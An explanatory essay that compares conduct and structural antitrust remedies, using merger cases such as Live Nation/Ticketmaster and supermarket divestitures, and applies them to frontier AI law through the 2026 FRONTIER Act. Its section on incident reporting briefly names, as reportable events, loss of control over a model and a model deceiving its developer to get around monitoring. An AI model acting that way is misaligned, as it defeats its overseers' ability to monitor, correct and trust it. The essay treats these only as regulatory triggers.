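# Conduct Remedies and Structural Remedies in Frontier AI Regulation

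## What conduct and structural remedies are

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, deals with firms that gain or keep market power by unlawful means and with mergers that would weaken competition. When a court or agency finds such a problem, the order it makes to address it is called a remedy. A conduct remedy, or behavioural remedy, requires or forbids certain behaviour and leaves the firm's ownership and assets unchanged. A structural remedy changes who owns which assets, usually through a forced sale (a divestiture) or the separation of a company into parts, or it blocks a merger.

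The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because lawmakers have begun to regulate the companies that train the most capable models, mostly through rules about conduct. These rules require developers to test their models, publish safety plans or submit to audits. They do not change the number of developers, who owns them or their ties to chip and cloud companies. It is an open question whether conduct rules can deal with every serious risk. Antitrust lawyers and economists have argued over a similar question for decades.

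In 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed a structural remedy when it let the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway merge on condition that they sell 168 stores. The merged company could not raise prices in those stores because it no longer owned them. Nocke and Rhodes (2025) use this example in *Optimal Merger Remedies*.

One example of a conduct remedy comes from the 2010 merger of Ticketmaster, the dominant seller of concert tickets in the United States, with Live Nation, the leading concert promoter. The worry was that the merged company would tell a venue to use its ticketing service or lose its concerts. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) allowed the merger but, for ten years, forbade the company to tie concerts to ticketing or to retaliate against a venue that chose another ticket seller. The company kept its concerts and its main ticketing business. Settlements often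 combine conduct and structural remedies, and this one also included the sale of a small ticketing division called Paciolan (Kwoka and Moss, 2011, *Behavioral Merger Remedies*).

### Forms between the two

Some remedies fall between these examples. *Merger remedies* (2025), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), distinguishes licences of patents and other intellectual property by how much of a continuing link remains between the parties. An exclusive licence that the owner can never revoke works much like a sale. If the rival still depends on the owner for updates or know-how, the licence is a conduct remedy, because the owner can still fail to provide them.

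**Compulsory access** requires a firm to supply its rivals with something they need. In the CMA's example, the company that makes most of an important component buys one of the three manufacturers that use it, which gives it a reason to serve the other two badly or not at all. An access order makes it keep selling to them, commonly on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, meaning roughly the terms it gives its own division. Equal terms give rivals only limited protection, because the firm can charge everyone the same high price, including its own division. Its component business gains whatever the division loses, while the rivals have no component business to offset their losses. Antitrust lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and the CMA may demand regular reports showing that the firm's own division covers its full costs.

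**Data sharing** requires a firm to give competitors data it holds. Unlike a firm that sells a supermarket, a firm that hands over a copy of its data keeps the original. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Merger Remedies Manual* (2020) makes this point about intangible assets in general, and adds that a buyer who must share an asset may invest less in it. A single transfer of a complete dataset is close to a divestiture. The herbicide suppliers Nufarm and AH Marks won approval for their 2009 merger partly by transferring data to another firm. A feed the firm must keep updating is closer to compulsory access, and gives the firm the same opportunities to delay or to provide poor quality.

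**Internal firewalls** bar one part of a company from passing confidential information to another. The component maker, for instance, knows what its customers' rivals have ordered and when, which would be useful to its own manufacturing division. Information gets past firewalls mainly through people. When Google bought the flight-search software company ITA in 2011, the DOJ's order let Google move staff across the firewall even if they knew rivals' secrets, provided they relied on "unaided memory" and had not memorised the material on purpose. John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, wrote in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Remedies* (2020) that he found it hard to believe anyone would think this enforceable.

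**Monitors** are independent people or firms, appointed by a court or under a settlement, who check whether a company is obeying an order. They can typically demand reports, and some can intervene in decisions. A monitor supports a remedy by making violations more likely to be noticed, but doesn't change what the company wants to do.

### Incentives and constraints

Kwoka (2017), in *Merger Remedies*, distinguishes the two kinds of remedy by how each affects the decisions of a profit-maximising firm. A structural remedy, such as an order to sell stores, changes the firm's incentives, while a conduct remedy leaves them in place and restricts how the firm may act on them. In conference slides from a year earlier, also titled *Merger Remedies*, Kwoka (2016) wrote that divestiture "harnesses incentives", while a conduct remedy "works only by defying them".

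The argument for divestiture is that selling the asset to an independent buyer keeps the number of separate decision-makers in the market the same. The buyer has no obligations or continuing ties to the seller. It wants profit and earns it by competing, so the agency can predict a competitive outcome without supervising anyone.

A conduct remedy lets a merger proceed, so the market loses an independent decision-maker, but it requires the merged firm to act for certain purposes as though the merger had not happened. Rivals depend on how well the firm does so. Kwoka and Moss find it paradoxical that the government permits a merger and then asks the firm to ignore the incentives the merger created. A firm in that position will look for gaps in the order, as Ticketmaster and Live Nation did. Their order prohibited making "Live Nation Entertainment Events" conditional on a venue's choice of ticket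 seller, and the company took this to mean that it could not withhold all events but could withhold some. In 2020 the DOJ described six episodes of threats or retaliation going back to 2012. It obtained clearer wording and a monitor, but Kwoka complained in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle that it obtained no fine for the preceding years.

A structural remedy can remove either the motive for harmful conduct or the means to carry it out. If the component maker has to sell its manufacturing division, it no longer has a manufacturer of its own to favour and would rather sell to everybody. Albertsons may still have wanted higher prices at the 168 stores, but it could not set them after selling the stores. A conduct order leaves both the motive and the means in place and relies on the penalty for disobeying it.

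The distinction between conduct and structural remedies is imperfect. In 2024 the CMA allowed the mobile operators Vodafone and Three to merge on the condition that they commit to an eight-year plan of network investment. This is formally a conduct remedy, but the CMA thought it could have a structural effect because an operator with a large, half-empty network has an incentive to lower prices to fill it. Structural remedies can also create bad incentives. *Merger Remedies* treats divestiture as the easy case, but *Revisiting Structural Remedies* points out that such remedies are less free of these problems than people had hoped. Merging firms would rather sell to a weak competitor than a strong one, and they know far more than the agency about which of their assets are any good. The firm's incentives after the order takes effect are therefore a better guide than whether the remedy is classed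 as conduct or structural.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the choice turns. Suppose a firm can gain $40 million a year from an act that a conduct order forbids, and the agency detects the act one time in four. A firm that weighs the odds coolly will obey only if the expected fine exceeds the gain:

¼ × fine > $40 million, so the fine must exceed $160 million.

If the agency also confiscates the $40 million whenever it catches the firm, the fine only needs to exceed $120 million, because the firm still pays the same total.

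Separation removes the firm's gain from the forbidden act, so nobody has to detect or fine anything. But if the two businesses save $15 million a year by operating together, separation loses that saving every year. To compare the two remedies, we also need the cost of supervision, say $5 million a year, and the harm the forbidden act does to other people, say $40 million a year. (This harm need not equal the firm's gain, and it may be far larger where safety is at stake.) We can leave the fine out of the comparison because it only moves money from the firm to the treasury.

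| Circumstances | Expected fine | Does the firm obey? | Yearly cost under the order | Yearly cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine $170m, detection 1 in 4 | $42.5m | Yes | $5m | $15m |
| Fine capped at $100m, detection 1 in 4 | $25m | No | $45m | $15m |
| Fine $170m, detection 1 in 10 | $17m | No | $45m | $15m |
| Fine capped at $100m, detection 1 in 2, supervision $12m | $50m | Yes | $12m | $15m |
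| Fine capped at $100m, detection 1 in 4, joint savings $60m | $25m | No | $45m | $60m |

With a large enough fine, the conduct order is the better remedy unless supervision costs more than the $15 million of savings. If the fine is capped at $100 million, separation is better unless the agency can raise its detection rate above 40 per cent. The agency could spend up to $10 million a year more on supervision to reach that rate, and the order would still be better than separation. In the last row, the order is worthless because the firm ignores it, and separation is too expensive. The cheapest course is to do nothing and accept $40 million of harm.

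The calculation leaves out the one-off cost of splitting a company, and no agency knows its own detection rate because it cannot count the breaches it missed. The calculation probably also makes conduct orders look better than they are. Bougette and Marty (2025), in *The Proper Scope of Antitrust*, note that authorities typically base fines on turnover rather than on the gains from the infringement, so a breach can remain profitable after the fine. The firm may also have used the breach to win a position that rivals can no longer challenge. In the Ticketmaster case, there was no fine for past breaches, and without a fine, no detection rate is high enough to deter a breach.

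### The standard case for each kind

The usual argument for structural remedies begins with the need to supervise a conduct order for as long as it lasts. Kwoka and Moss found that two American regulators, for energy and for communications, each spent close to 15 per cent of its 2010 budget on oversight and enforcement. Antitrust agencies have no comparable staff; their lawyers investigate a case and then move on to another. When a judge examined the 2011 settlement that let the cable company Comcast take over NBC Universal, the government conceded at a public hearing that it could not enforce the settlement.

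Firms may **evade** conduct remedies. The CMA warns that an order may be too vague to enforce (for example, one requiring "fair and reasonable" terms), and that a firm barred from one harmful act may turn to another, such as reducing quality when its prices are capped. Closing these gaps makes the order longer and harder to monitor, and can distort the market in unintended ways.

Both problems stem from a shortage of information. If a venue loses a concert after changing ticket sellers, the agency, which did not see the negotiations, cannot easily tell whether the venue was punished or another venue made a better offer. The venue may have a good idea, but it still needs concerts and so has reason to keep quiet. Divestiture also takes information, but mostly at the start, when the agency must work out which assets a buyer needs and which buyer can use them. In May 2025 the FTC required the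 software companies Synopsys and Ansys to sell several lines of business before merging (Ferguson, 2025, *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*). According to Mondaq's *FTC Allows $35 Billion Merger to Go Through With a Divestiture*, the chairman wanted the sale of a standalone business, or something very close to one, with everything the buyer would need to compete.

The best argument for conduct remedies is that structural remedies can sacrifice efficiencies. The U.S. Department of Justice (DOJ) gave the example of a firm that ships widgets and gadgets through one distribution system, where splitting the system may make both products cost more to deliver. Some assets cannot operate on their own. An airline route depends on the network that feeds it, and Kwoka concedes that for this reason the DOJ had no obvious structural remedy in a series of airline mergers. Even so, the DOJ's 2020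 manual, which it withdrew in 2022, accepted a conduct remedy on its own only if the merging firms could prove that the efficiencies were large, that no structural remedy was available, that the conduct remedy would completely cure the harm, and that it could be enforced effectively.

**Reversibility** also favours conduct orders, up to a point. An agency can let an order lapse or ask a court to amend it, whereas a sale is meant to last, and the CMA normally bars the seller from buying the asset back for ten years. Being able to reverse a measure is useful when the size of the danger is uncertain, but firms can also try to get an order loosened. The regional Bell telephone companies spent years trying to loosen the restrictions in the 1984 decree that had broken up AT&T.

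Neither kind of remedy is generally faster, because speed depends on when the agency acts. Blocking a merger before it closes is quick and straightforward. Undoing one afterwards is "really hard — structurally, legally, and politically", according to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026). A conduct order can bind a firm as soon as it takes effect, although the CMA finds that a workable one is harder to draft than a sale during a short first review.

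Legal systems differ in which kind of remedy they favour. A forced sale interferes with property rights, while a conduct order interferes with freedom of contract. Bougette and Marty explain that European authorities nearly always choose conduct orders when they find that a firm has abused its dominance, partly because courts scrutinise forced sales so closely. American doctrine favours structural remedies in principle, but courts seldom impose them on monopolists. For mergers, the law firm Davis Polk reported in 2025 that both American antitrust agencies were again open to divestitures but still sceptical of promises about behaviour. Both kinds of remedy have failed in some past cases.

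### From remedies to safety rules

An antitrust remedy follows a court's finding of an unlawful act or a proposed merger between two companies, and it is measured against that event. The CMA aims to restore competition to the level that would have prevailed without the merger, and the U.S. Department of Justice asked for a logical link between the violation and the remedy. By contrast, a legislature sets a safety law in advance to prevent harm, and the law applies to firms that may have done nothing wrong. Measures of this sort are *conduct rules* and *structural rules*. A testing mandate, meaning a legal duty to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities or to have a developer's safety practices assessed, is a conduct rule. Structural separation, which forbids a firm at one stage of a supply chain from owning a firm at another, is a structural rule.

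A remedy developed in individual cases can become a general rule. The European Union's Digital Markets Act took obligations that had grown out of individual antitrust cases and applied them in advance to every large platform it designates a "gatekeeper". Bougette and Marty attribute this change to the length and difficulty of the earlier proceedings.

Antitrust reasoning is harder to apply to safety law. Divestiture makes use of the profit motive in antitrust because it creates another independent firm seeking profit, which is what an antitrust agency wants. But a second AI company is not safer than the first merely because it is independent, and competition between the two may push both to move faster. Anyone who proposes a structural rule for safety therefore has to explain which dangerous motive it removes.

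A developer profits from skipping a precaution, but a resulting disaster might do more damage than the company could ever pay for. In that case, a fine imposed afterwards deters too little, however large its nominal amount. This is an argument for penalizing developers for skipping tests, which an inspector can discover before anyone is hurt.

### The vocabulary of frontier AI

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples. Statutes define the term differently, often by the amount of computation used in training or by the developer's revenue, so a company can qualify under one law but not another.

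*Release* means making a model available to people outside the company. Most frontier developers keep the model on servers they control and let customers use it through an app or a programming interface, so they can change or withdraw it later. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download, and cannot recall the copies.

*Internal use* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it releases the model. Staff may use the model to write software or help with research on its successor. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover this use. Breaches are also harder to detect because there are no customers or rivals to notice them and complain, and antitrust agencies rely heavily on such complaints.

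People in the industry describe the AI supply chain in layers. At the bottom are specialised chips, many of them designed by Nvidia. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power, which developers use to train and run models. A firm that owns several layers is vertically integrated. Google is a clear example because it designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models. Other companies are linked by investments and long supply contracts that stop short of ownership. Regulators must decide which of these links fall under merger control, the government's review of deals that give one firm control or significant influence over another. A cloud company that owns a developer and also rents computing power to that developer's rivals is in the same position as the component maker, and some scholars and advocates have proposed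 separating the layers for that reason.

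## How merger remedies have performed

Antitrust agencies have attached remedies to mergers for decades, and economists have studied the results of some of those mergers, but there is less evidence than that long history would suggest. Most of it covers prices, jobs and sales in ordinary markets such as groceries and concert tickets. We can learn something from it about how firms respond to remedies, but nothing directly about safety.

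### Prices after mergers

Kwoka gathered about 50 published studies of completed mergers, with about 120 price results for individual products. Such studies usually use a method called difference-in-differences. If the price of the merged firm's product rose by 9 per cent, and the price of a similar product unaffected by the merger rose by 2 per cent over the same period, the estimated effect of the merger is a 7 per cent increase. Kwoka then used public records to identify which mergers had remedies and of what kind. By his strict test, a remedy works only if the merger causes no price increase at all.

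Prices rose by an average of 7.2 per cent across all the mergers, 7.1 per cent where the firms had sold assets, and 16.0 per cent where they had accepted a conduct remedy. Taken at face value, these averages mean that divestitures had no effect on price rises and that conduct remedies made them larger.

The averages cannot support that reading, because agencies impose remedies on mergers they expect to cause harm, whereas the overall average also includes mergers they cleared. A rise of 7.1 per cent after a divestiture could therefore be a large improvement on what would otherwise have happened, or no improvement. The problem is worse for conduct remedies. Agencies tend to use them where a divestiture is not feasible, as in the airline mergers, and these may be the hardest cases to fix by any means. If one such merger would have raised prices by 25 per cent without a remedy, a conduct order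 that held the rise to 16 per cent would have prevented 9 percentage points of the increase, but it would still look like a failure in Kwoka's comparison.

The comparison is also less reliable than the 120 price results make it seem. *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (Vita, 2018) points out that only ten of the mergers had remedies, six of them divestitures and four conduct remedies. With four cases, a single extreme one can dominate the average. For example, three price rises of 8 per cent and one of 40 per cent would average the 16 per cent that Kwoka reported.

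Michael Vita was a senior economist at the FTC, one of the two agencies whose remedies Kwoka was judging. His rejoinder followed a longer critique he wrote with Osinski. That critique, *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, objected that some of the mergers dated from the 1970s and that other bodies, such as the Department of Transportation for airlines, had handled some of them. Those cases are weak evidence of how the antitrust agencies perform today.

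Their main complaint was statistical. When economists combine estimates from several studies, they normally give more weight to the precise ones, using the formula

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

where the standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. Take two invented results, a price rise of 2 per cent with a standard error of 1 point and a rise of 20 per cent with a standard error of 10 points. Their simple average is 11 per cent. The weights are 1 and 0.01, so the weighted average is about 2.2 per cent. Kwoka did not weight his results this way. He also gave no standard errors for his averages, so nobody can tell whether the gap between 7 and 16 per cent is more than noise.

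Kwoka replied in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (Kwoka 2017), before the critique reached print. As Vita quotes the reply, Kwoka defended the older cases as proper subjects for study and called the weighting method infeasible for research of this kind. He acknowledged that some of his findings rested on too few observations for standard tests. He also conceded that he had wrongly included one merger, between the microfilm companies Xidex and Kalvar, among the divestitures. Without it, the average price rise fell from 7.0 to 5.6 per cent, which he thought was still well above zero. If both figures are simple averages, over six mergers and then five, prices rose by about 14 per cent after the dropped merger (6 × 7.0 − 5 × 5.6).

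Vita has the stronger statistical argument. He found that the textbook Kwoka preferred also recommends weighting by precision, and he replied that if the sample is too small for statistical tests, it is also too small to support sweeping conclusions. But his critique leaves open whether the remedies worked. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Kwoka had long favoured stricter enforcement and Vita's agency had negotiated some of the remedies.

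Results from Europe are more favourable to remedies. Kwoka's slides include a study of 27 European Union mergers in which researchers at the University of East Anglia used the same method. Prices rose by 5.1 per cent after mergers that the authorities cleared without conditions, but by only 0.6 per cent after mergers with a remedy. The European figures do not separate conduct remedies from divestitures, and they have the same selection problem. Still, such a small increase after remedied mergers in one large jurisdiction makes it hard to argue that remedies generally fail.

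### What happens to the businesses that firms sell

In a staff study, the FTC (2017) examined 89 of its own merger orders from 2006 to 2012, focusing mainly on how the buyers of divested businesses and assets fared. It counted a buyer as successful if the buyer maintained or restored the competition that the merger would have eliminated. The FTC reported that, by this standard, every buyer of an ongoing business succeeded, as did most buyers of selected assets.

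An ongoing business already has the staff, customers and suppliers it needs to operate. Selected assets might be a factory, a product line or a set of patents, and the buyer has to supply whatever is missing. The difference in results fits the usual explanation for failed divestitures, which is that the seller keeps something the buyer turns out to need. The FTC had learned this from an earlier study in 1999 and afterwards more often required an "upfront buyer", meaning that the merging firms had to find an acceptable buyer before the agency would allow the merger.

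How well remedies appear to have performed depends heavily on what counts as success. In his slides on the 1999 study, Kwoka reported that the divested assets were still in the market in 75 per cent of cases, and noted that the FTC had not evaluated the effect on competition. Five years earlier, he and Moss had cited the same study as finding that only a minority of remedies fully restored competition. A divested asset can stay in use without putting much pressure on prices. The standard in the 2017 study requires more than survival, but it leaves room for judgement, and the agency was judging its own decisions.

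Supermarkets provide a more direct test, because economists can follow individual stores. Since 1990, supermarket companies have divested more than 600 American stores in 26 mergers. In a 2026 working paper, Dong, Koh and colleagues matched about three quarters of these stores to government records of employment and pay, then compared each one with other supermarkets of similar age, size, location and chain status. They excluded other stores in the divested stores' local markets, and stores belonging to the merging firms or the buyers, because the divestiture might have affected those as well.

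One year after the sale, employment at the divested stores had fallen by about a third, compared with 3 per cent at comparison stores. Roughly half of the decline came from closures. Divested stores were 13 percentage points more likely to close within a year and 17 points more likely to close within five. Among stores that stayed open for five years, employment at divested stores fell by 17 per cent more than at comparable survivors after one year, and by 13 per cent more after five. In two mergers with sales data, sales at the divested stores fell by 20 to 30 per cent relative to the comparison group.

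This is partly because the merging firms chose which stores to sell. In the case studies, the stores they sold already had lower sales and profit margins than nearby stores they kept. The buyers' existing stores also tended to have lower revenue than the merging firms' stores. In one large divestiture, sales fell sharply at stores that went to buyers with few other stores, and rose at stores that went to buyers with larger networks. Dong and colleagues suggest that a supermarket needs a distribution network, attractive own-brand products and the right balance of price and quality. A buyer who acquires only the stores has to find these elsewhere.

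The stores were already weak when they were sold, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the sale itself caused. Some of them might have shrunk under their old owners. That question is secondary for an agency, because if the purpose of the sale was to replace a competitor, a store that closes within a year has not done so, whatever the reason. The study does not measure prices or compare the sales with conduct remedies, so it cannot show that an agency would have done better to let the chains keep the stores and promise to hold prices down. According to the study, other industries would probably look different, because supermarkets may be especially difficult to transfer.

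This partly reconciles the supermarket results with the FTC's. A group of stores taken from two chains is closer to selected assets than to a complete business. The FTC's perfect record came from cases in which the buyers acquired a business that was already operating.

### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

Averages show little about how a remedy fails in practice. The 2010 order that let Ticketmaster merge with Live Nation is old enough to trace from its terms to a jury verdict.

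In 2008 Ticketmaster had contracts with more than 80 per cent of large American venues. Live Nation promoted about a third of major concerts and had begun to compete with Ticketmaster in selling tickets. According to Kwoka and Moss (Kwoka had advised the states that joined the investigation), the merger was a problem both because it removed Ticketmaster's only sizeable challenger and because it gave one company control of the concerts that venues wanted and the ticketing service that most of them used.

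The DOJ tried to solve the first problem by creating new competitors. Ticketmaster had to sell Paciolan to a small, mainly regional ticket seller and license its basic ticketing software, Host, to AEG, the second-largest concert promoter. The DOJ expected AEG to use Host to sell tickets for its own events and then compete for other venues. AEG was slow to start, and the Host licence contributed nothing to the ticketing service that AEG built with a start-up called Outbox and launched in 2011.

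For the second problem, the DOJ relied on the ten-year ban against retaliating and against tying concerts to ticketing. The order also barred the company from requiring venues that use Ticketmaster to take Live Nation's concerts, and from using ticketing data in its other businesses.

Two other settlements from that period relied even more on rules of this kind. For seven years after it took over NBC Universal, Comcast had to offer programming to online video services on "economically equivalent" terms, defined in the settlement as terms that "reasonably approximate" those given to cable and satellite distributors. Google had to license ITA's flight-search software to travel websites for five years on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and to run a website where they could complain about Google's compliance. Kwoka and Moss had doubts about all three settlements in 2011, when it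 was too early to assess the results.

The Ticketmaster remedy ran into trouble quickly. The DOJ obtained clearer wording and a monitor in 2020, but abandoned that approach in 2024, when it and a large group of states sued Live Nation for monopolisation and asked the court to order the sale of Ticketmaster. According to the complaint, as summarised in Paul, Weiss' *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict*, Ticketmaster controlled at least 80 per cent of ticketing at major concert venues, about the same share as before the merger. Live Nation controlled about 60 per cent of concert promotion at major venues and 60 of the top 100 amphitheatres.

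Live Nation called a breakup implausible. It pointed out that monopolisation cases rarely end in divestiture and that the normal remedy is an order against the unlawful practice. The last breakup carried out in such a case was AT&T's in the early 1980s. A court later ordered the breakup of Microsoft, but an appeals court overturned the order.

The trial opened in March 2026, and a week later the DOJ changed course again and settled. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, sets out the terms. Live Nation keeps Ticketmaster, and the existing ban on retaliation continues for another eight years. New exclusive ticketing contracts may last at most four years. At amphitheatres that Live Nation owns, Ticketmaster may charge a service fee of no more than 15 per cent, and outside promoters may sell up to half of the tickets through other companies. The settlement includes a structural remedy,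 the sale of 13 venues, but otherwise relies on the 2010 approach with more detailed rules.

Thirty-three states and Washington, D.C. continued the case without the DOJ, and on 15 April the jury found in their favour on every core federal antitrust claim. It found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues and that fans had overpaid by an average of $1.72 per ticket, which federal law triples to $5.16 in damages. It also found that Live Nation had unlawfully required artists to use it as their promoter if they wanted to play its large amphitheatres. The 2010 prohibitions did not cover that practice because they protected only venues' choice of ticket seller.

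In May the states asked the judge, Arun Subramanian, to order the sale of Ticketmaster, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Seek Live Nation Breakup after Antitrust Win* (2026). He also has the DOJ's competing settlement before him. The DOJ told the court that its deal would free artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. That is probably true, since Live Nation plans to appeal and litigation could hold up any breakup order into 2028. But faster relief will do little good if the company gets around the new rules as it did the old ones.

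In September, the ticket seller SeatGeek, AEG and an association of independent venues asked the judge to reject the settlement (Houghton 2026, *NIVA, Rivals Slam Live Nation's DOJ Settlement*). The 2010 licence was supposed to turn AEG into a competitor to Ticketmaster. In October, Live Nation disclosed that its chief executive had spoken to President Trump in February, before the deal. The states want the judge to examine those contacts when he reviews, under the Tunney Act, whether the settlement serves the public interest.

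By late November 2026, the judge had not ruled on the settlement or on Live Nation's requests to set aside the verdict or hold a new trial. In those requests, the company disputes how the markets were defined. If the verdict stands, a trial over the remedy could begin in February 2027. As a fallback, the states ask for the sale of more venues and for rules opening Ticketmaster's systems to other companies.

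It is fair to criticise the DOJ for relying, in its 2010 order, on a licence that its recipient did not use and on prohibitions that Live Nation tested for years. The DOJ eventually concluded that only a sale would be enough, then changed its mind. But the order is not to blame for everything the jury found. Ticketmaster was dominant before the merger, and blocking the deal would have left it dominant, though with a serious challenger. The jury was also deciding whether Live Nation had broken antitrust law, not whether it had broken the order.

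### The case for refusing remedies

Some critics of merger remedies want agencies to stop negotiating them. In *Fix It or Forget It*, Kwoka and Waller propose that agencies accept no conduct remedies and only limited divestitures. Companies that wanted to fix a harmful merger would have to do so before seeking approval, by selling the overlapping business or committing to sell it. The agency would assess the merger as filed and either allow it or sue to block it.

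Kwoka and Waller's rule would give a merging supermarket chain a reason to offer good stores and a capable buyer at the outset. When an agency negotiates, a chain can offer its weakest stores to a weak buyer, then make a better offer if the agency objects. Under the rule, the chain could not make a second offer during the review, so a poor package would put the whole merger at risk. The agency would still have to recognise a bad package, however, and the merging firms would still know more about their stores than it did.

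*Revisiting Structural Remedies* reports that in 2021 the FTC challenged 18 mergers and settled five, while the DOJ challenged 14 and settled nine. Leaders of the two American agencies then announced that they would rather litigate than settle, and the agencies began to move away from settlements. By 2025, both were accepting divestitures again, according to Davis Polk.

The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, objected that ending negotiated remedies would ignore the FTC's own evidence of their success. The objection has some merit against a ban on divestitures, particularly sales of ongoing businesses, and the European price results support it. Dong and colleagues report the findings least favorable to divestitures, but they ask for closer scrutiny of the assets and buyers and do not call for an end to divestitures.

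Refusing a remedy is also a gamble, because the agency may lose in court and get nothing. Suppose that a merger would raise prices by 10 per cent and that a mediocre remedy would limit the rise to 6 per cent. If the agency has a probability *p* of blocking the merger, the expected rise from going to court is

10 × (1 − *p*) per cent,

which is below 6 per cent only if *p* is greater than 0.4. Litigation costs and any efficiencies lost with the merger would push that threshold higher. The cost of supervising a conduct remedy would push it lower. An agency with a strong case should therefore be much less willing to settle for a doubtful remedy than an agency with a weak one, which is a more modest rule than Kwoka and Waller's and fits the available evidence better.

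The proposal to block mergers also works only while a merger is pending. Live Nation and Ticketmaster merged in 2010, so the court now has to choose between imposing rules on the merged company and breaking it up. If a company became dominant without buying a competitor, the agency had no merger to block.

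## The FRONTIER Act as a set of conduct rules

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main frontier AI bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, consists almost entirely of conduct rules. It would require developers to write and follow safety plans, admit outside inspectors and report serious incidents, and it would let the government suspend work on a dangerous model. None of these duties would require a developer to sell shares or data centres.

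Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It supplies legislative text for one part of their earlier, longer draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed six sponsors, three from each party, and no action since the House had referred the bill to two committees. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pressing for a committee session that month and wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). By 17 September, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House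 floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Which companies the bill covers

A company becomes a frontier developer under the bill when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later training of the same model, such as fine-tuning, counts towards the total. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations.

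Two size tests add duties for bigger companies. Both use revenue and AI spending over the previous three years and include the company's affiliates.

| Level | Size test over three years | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | A public report with each new model it releases; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; registration; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
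| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company reaches the next level only if it meets both a spending test and a revenue test. A press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the spending test as a way to spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape", but the revenue test can also exempt companies that are not small. A developer that had spent $15 billion on AI and sold nothing would stay on the lowest level, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. If it used its models only in-house, it would not have to publish reports on them either. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the government could still issue an emergency order against it.

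The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This would matter if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computation. The bill directs officials to consider such improvements but gives them no power to widen its coverage in response.

### What developers would have to do

The central document is the framework, in which a large developer must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it reduces the danger, how it protects the weights from theft and how it makes its staff follow the plan. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. A developer that failed to follow its own framework would violate federal law. It can change the framework, but must publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change.

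The bill provides for two outside reviews. An auditor checks every year whether a large developer has kept to its framework. At very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organisation" also checks whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. Suppose a framework promises two days of testing whether a model can help with biological weapons. A developer that tested for two days would satisfy the auditor on this point, but the verifier could conclude that two days is too short.

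A developer meets the verifier's standard if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The standard sets no ceiling on risk, so a model that promised enormous medical benefits could carry a risk that would be unacceptable in a model for writing advertisements. The bill also does not specify whose benefits count, and a developer will usually have the more detailed evidence about benefits.

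The verifier must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier must file a further report within a week.

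However, the bill does not plainly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. The penalties cover refusing access, failing to hire a verifier, missing a report or misleading the government. A developer that cooperates fully but receives a bad opinion may be able to continue unless the risk is serious and imminent enough for an emergency order. The bill calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap. But that phrase appears among the rules for licensing verifiers and may apply only to them.

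Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Members of the public could also send confidential reports. This might help with incidents inside a company, which outsiders seldom see, although the bill does not protect employees who report their employer.

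The ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That would hurt a company near the bottom of the very large category, but the cap is fixed, so it matters less as revenue grows. Its deterrent effect also depends on the chance of detection, as in the earlier calculation. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

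State attorneys general could also enforce most of these duties, but a state's case would stop if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. It could resume if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. In the Live Nation case, the states won a jury verdict after the DOJ settled. Under this bill, a federal settlement that a court entered as a binding judgment would probably have kept their case on hold.

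### Regulating the company instead of the model

The FRONTIER Act regulates developers' internal conduct as well as the release of models. A framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, and a large developer must normally send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. The verifier's work and emergency orders also cover internal use, and an emergency order can stop a model's development before anyone uses it. These provisions matter because a model can cause harm without leaving the company. The verifier must also assess the developer's governance, including how it makes and enforces decisions about risk.

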